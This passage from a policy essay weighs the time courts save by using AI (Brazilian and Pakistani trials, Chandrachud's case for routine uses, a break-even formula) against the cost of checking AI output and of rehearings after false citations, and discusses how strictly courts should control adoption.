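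Pierri and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they measured documents rather than finished cases. If the next stage depends on a judge who is already fully booked, faster summonses will only increase the number of cases waiting for her. IDB's *Digital Tools Improve the Efficiency of Justice Services in Brazil* (2026) reports much shorter cases in the same state, but it credits a package that included automation, new infrastructure and training, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from AI. Ferrari and colleagues repeat a claim from IBM, which sells AI systems, that some systems cut processing time by more than half.

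The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT is the only one of these trials to measure finished cases. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where more judges had received the chatbot and specific training with districts where fewer had. A district with the median share of such judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, a gain of 6.3% on an average of roughly 29,200. The judges did not report working longer hours. Judges who received the chatbot but only a general technology course used it far less, so the gain probably depended on the specific training, which took six evening lectures.

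A gain of 6.3% is like adding one judge for every 16, and a newer model might achieve more. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saved about $38 for every dollar spent, or at least $10 on cautious assumptions. They priced the extra cases at what more judges would have cost. But a gain of this size would not clear a backlog like India's. If the Delhi High Court had finished 6.3% more cases in July, the total would still have been about 1,000 below the number filed.

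### Chandrachud's case for boring AI

D. Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, said on 28 November 2026 that "the best use of AI in a court is the boring one". He recommended AI for transcription, translation, listing and checking filings for defects, according to Prokerala's *AI best suited for routine court work, not deciding cases* (2026). He called it a tragedy that judges spend their time on work that should occupy them least, and said the trouble begins when courts ask AI to do something more interesting.

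The Brazilian result supports him, since preparing summonses is dull work and the gain was large. The judges in the Pakistani trial also had a lot of dull work. Before the trial, they reported spending 11.5 hours a week on administration, or about 26 minutes for each case they decided. But they spent even longer on research and writing, so a court that used AI only for routine work would give up part of the possible saving.

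Mistakes in routine work can also do harm, since one wrong word in a transcript can change a verdict. Chandrachud wants people to verify every translation, citation and piece of research that AI produces. This checking removes some of the risk but takes up some of the time saved, so whether AI still saves time overall depends on the task.

### The trade-off in hours

The net time that a tool saves per case is

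*h* − *a* − *v* − *qR*.

Here *h* is the number of hours the work takes without the tool, *a* is the number it takes with the tool before checking, and *v* is the number spent checking. The last term is the expected number of hours lost to serious errors, where *q* is the chance that such an error survives the checks and *R* is the number of hours needed to redo the case. Stenographers and tired judges make serious errors too, so *q* should strictly be the extra risk that the tool adds, which would be negative for a tool more accurate than the people it replaces.

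The tool breaks even when *q* equals (*h* − *a* − *v*) / *R*. The example below uses invented numbers, including 20 hours to redo a case, to show how the formula works.

| Hours per case, for illustration | Transcription | Research | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool (*h*) | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| With the tool, before checking (*a*) | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Checking (*v*) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Saving before counting errors | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
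| Break-even *q* | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| *q* if only errors that affect the result count | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Net saving | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| *q* if any invented precedent voids the decision | 1% | 5% | 8% |
| Net saving | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

Drafting has the lowest break-even point because checking a draft for omissions means reading the file.

The last two rows show the effect of the July judgment's rule on void decisions. In the research column, an invented ruling gets past the checks in five cases out of 100 but affects the result in only one. A court redoes only that case under the ordinary approach, but all five under the July rule. Drafting saves 36 minutes a case under the ordinary approach and loses 36 under the July rule. Transcription is unaffected because the rule covers only precedents, which also supports Chandrachud's advice.

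The rule can also raise *R*, because every witness may have to be heard again after a decision is voided. If each rehearing takes 40 hours, using AI for research in this example would lose half an hour per case instead of saving time.

But these figures are for a judge who reads the main authorities and doesn't look up every citation. Looking up ten citations at two minutes each takes 20 minutes. If that reduces the number of cases with an invented ruling from five in 100 to one in 100, it saves an average of 48 minutes of rehearing per case under the July rule. Under the ordinary approach it saves only about ten, so a court that considered only its own time would skip the check. The July rule is harsh, but under it a court that looks up citations spends less time overall than one that doesn't.

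The judge who skips the check saves 20 minutes, but another judge may spend 20 hours on the rehearing. That strengthens the case for automatic citation checks, which take almost none of the first judge's time.

### The bill for six false citations

The Mumbai tribunal put Essel into insolvency on 28 August 2024, and the Supreme Court of India cancelled the order on 2 July 2026, after 673 days. The tribunal then decided the case again, which left the parties where they had started, four days short of two years after its first order.

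The false citations didn't cause all of this delay. Pooja Ramesh Singh disputed the guarantee on other grounds and would probably have appealed anyway. But the parties clearly lost the chance of a final answer in July 2026. The Supreme Court heard brief arguments on the guarantee then, and might have settled the dispute if the order under appeal had been sound. Instead, the tribunal had to make a new order, and the losing side can try to appeal against that one too.

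Looking up six rulings would have taken half an hour at most. If the judges and lawyers wasted 100 hours, which is a plausible guess, then spending half an hour on checks in every case would save as much time as it takes even if it prevented only one such failure in 200 cases.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the number of cases as fixed, but AI also makes it cheaper to sue. Garfield Law, which the Supreme Court of India held up as an example, helps people recover small debts that might not justify a solicitor's fee. Pierri and colleagues, citing Shah and Levy (2026), warn that AI may increase the volume of litigation. A small increase would be enough to cancel the benefit. If AI helped the Delhi High Court finish 6.3% more cases and the public file 5% more, the backlog would grow about as fast as it does now.

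That might not be a failure, though it would look like one in the statistics. Some of the new cases would come from people with good claims who could never afford to bring them, and a longer queue may be fairer than a shorter one that excludes them. Others would come from people whom a chatbot had encouraged to bring hopeless claims, and a court that counts only its backlog can't distinguish the two groups.

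The formula also counts only the court's hours, so it leaves out the winner's second legal bill when a decision is void. An average saving can hide such losses completely. If a tool saves an hour in each of 99 cases and adds 20 hours to the hundredth, it saves 79 hours overall, but the family in the hundredth case is worse off.

Errors may also come in batches. In the earlier example of a supplier that switched to a cheaper model, judges received about 660 extra defective summaries before the next audit. If one in ten led to a wrong decision, the court would face 66 rehearings at once. At 20 hours each, they would take one judge about eight months.

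Refusing a useful tool also does harm, but nobody records it. India's draft regulations require an officer to report a summary that nearly lost someone an appeal, but they don't require anyone to report that a prisoner spent an extra month awaiting trial because his court was still taking evidence by hand. A committee that receives reports of every error but none of the delays will tend to be too cautious, which is the best argument for the draft's presumption in favour of adoption.

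### Strict control or faster adoption

The first argument for strict control is that the measured gains from AI are modest. If the best evidence shows a 6.3% increase in finished cases, a court loses little by waiting a year to test a tool properly, and it avoids the risk of having to reopen hundreds of decisions. Courts can also add capacity without introducing new kinds of error. In November 2026, India's law minister proposed evening courts staffed by retired judges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Proposes Evening Courts Initiative To Clear Pending Cases* (2026). Retired judges cost more than software, but courts already know how to correct judges' mistakes.

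People who favour faster adoption can reply that, in a system with tens of millions of cases, even a modest 6.3% would mean a great many people getting an answer sooner, and that current models are better than the ones in the trial. Delay harms people every day, whereas a serious AI error is only a possibility, and careful checking can make such errors rarer. A court also learns nothing by waiting unless it runs a trial in the meantime, and too many of India's pilots seem to have gone on for years without one.

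AI still saves time on transcription and routine documents after careful checking, and somebody can usually correct a mistake before the judgment, so a court that waits for perfect evidence is probably doing more harm than good. It should adopt these tools in some courtrooms, chosen at random, and compare the results with those in the rest. With drafting, however, the benefit nearly disappears once a judge checks the draft properly, so any time a court saved would probably come mostly from checking less.

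### Lighter checks and a second hearing

One compromise is to make control stricter as the stakes rise. A critique of India's draft published by Chambers and Partners argues that the draft sorts uses too crudely into permitted and forbidden, and that its disclosure rule catches trivial uses. The critique favours the approach of Singapore's courts, where people don't have to declare AI use in advance but must be ready to identify the AI-generated parts and explain how they checked them. This saves time on the many filings that nobody questions. The critique also calls for safeguards to depend on local capacity. That is sensible if it means that courts without technical staff adopt AI later, but not if it means that they adopt it with fewer checks.

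Deciding which tasks are low-stakes is difficult. Ferrari and colleagues class detecting time-barred lawsuits as a low-risk use, yet a claim that is out of time is lost, however good it was. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab warn that a scheduling tool that gave priority by age, gender or profession could disadvantage everyone else. How much harm an undetected error would do, and how likely the person affected is to notice it, are better guides than the name of the task. A misspelt name in a hearing notice does little harm and somebody will probably point it out, so a clerk can check one notice in 20, but a judge needs to check every claim that a program marks as out of time.

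DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab also recommend letting litigants opt out of AI and giving them a way to complain. A stronger safeguard is a right to a full human rehearing, in which a judge who hasn't seen the AI's work decides the case from the beginning. This could make a quick first decision acceptable in small disputes, if the law allowed such a decision.

A court can offer a right to a rehearing and still save time. Suppose a small claim takes three hours of court time with an ordinary hearing and half an hour when a judge reviews an AI-drafted decision. If parties then ask for a rehearing in half of cases, the court spends an average of two hours per case, an hour less than before. It loses time only if they ask in more than 83% of cases.

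A debtor who wants to delay payment will always ask for a rehearing, so the court might require him to deposit the money first, with an exception for people who can't afford to. The new judge must not see the first decision until she has formed her own view, or it may anchor her. The rehearing also has to come soon, or the delay would deter most people from asking for one.
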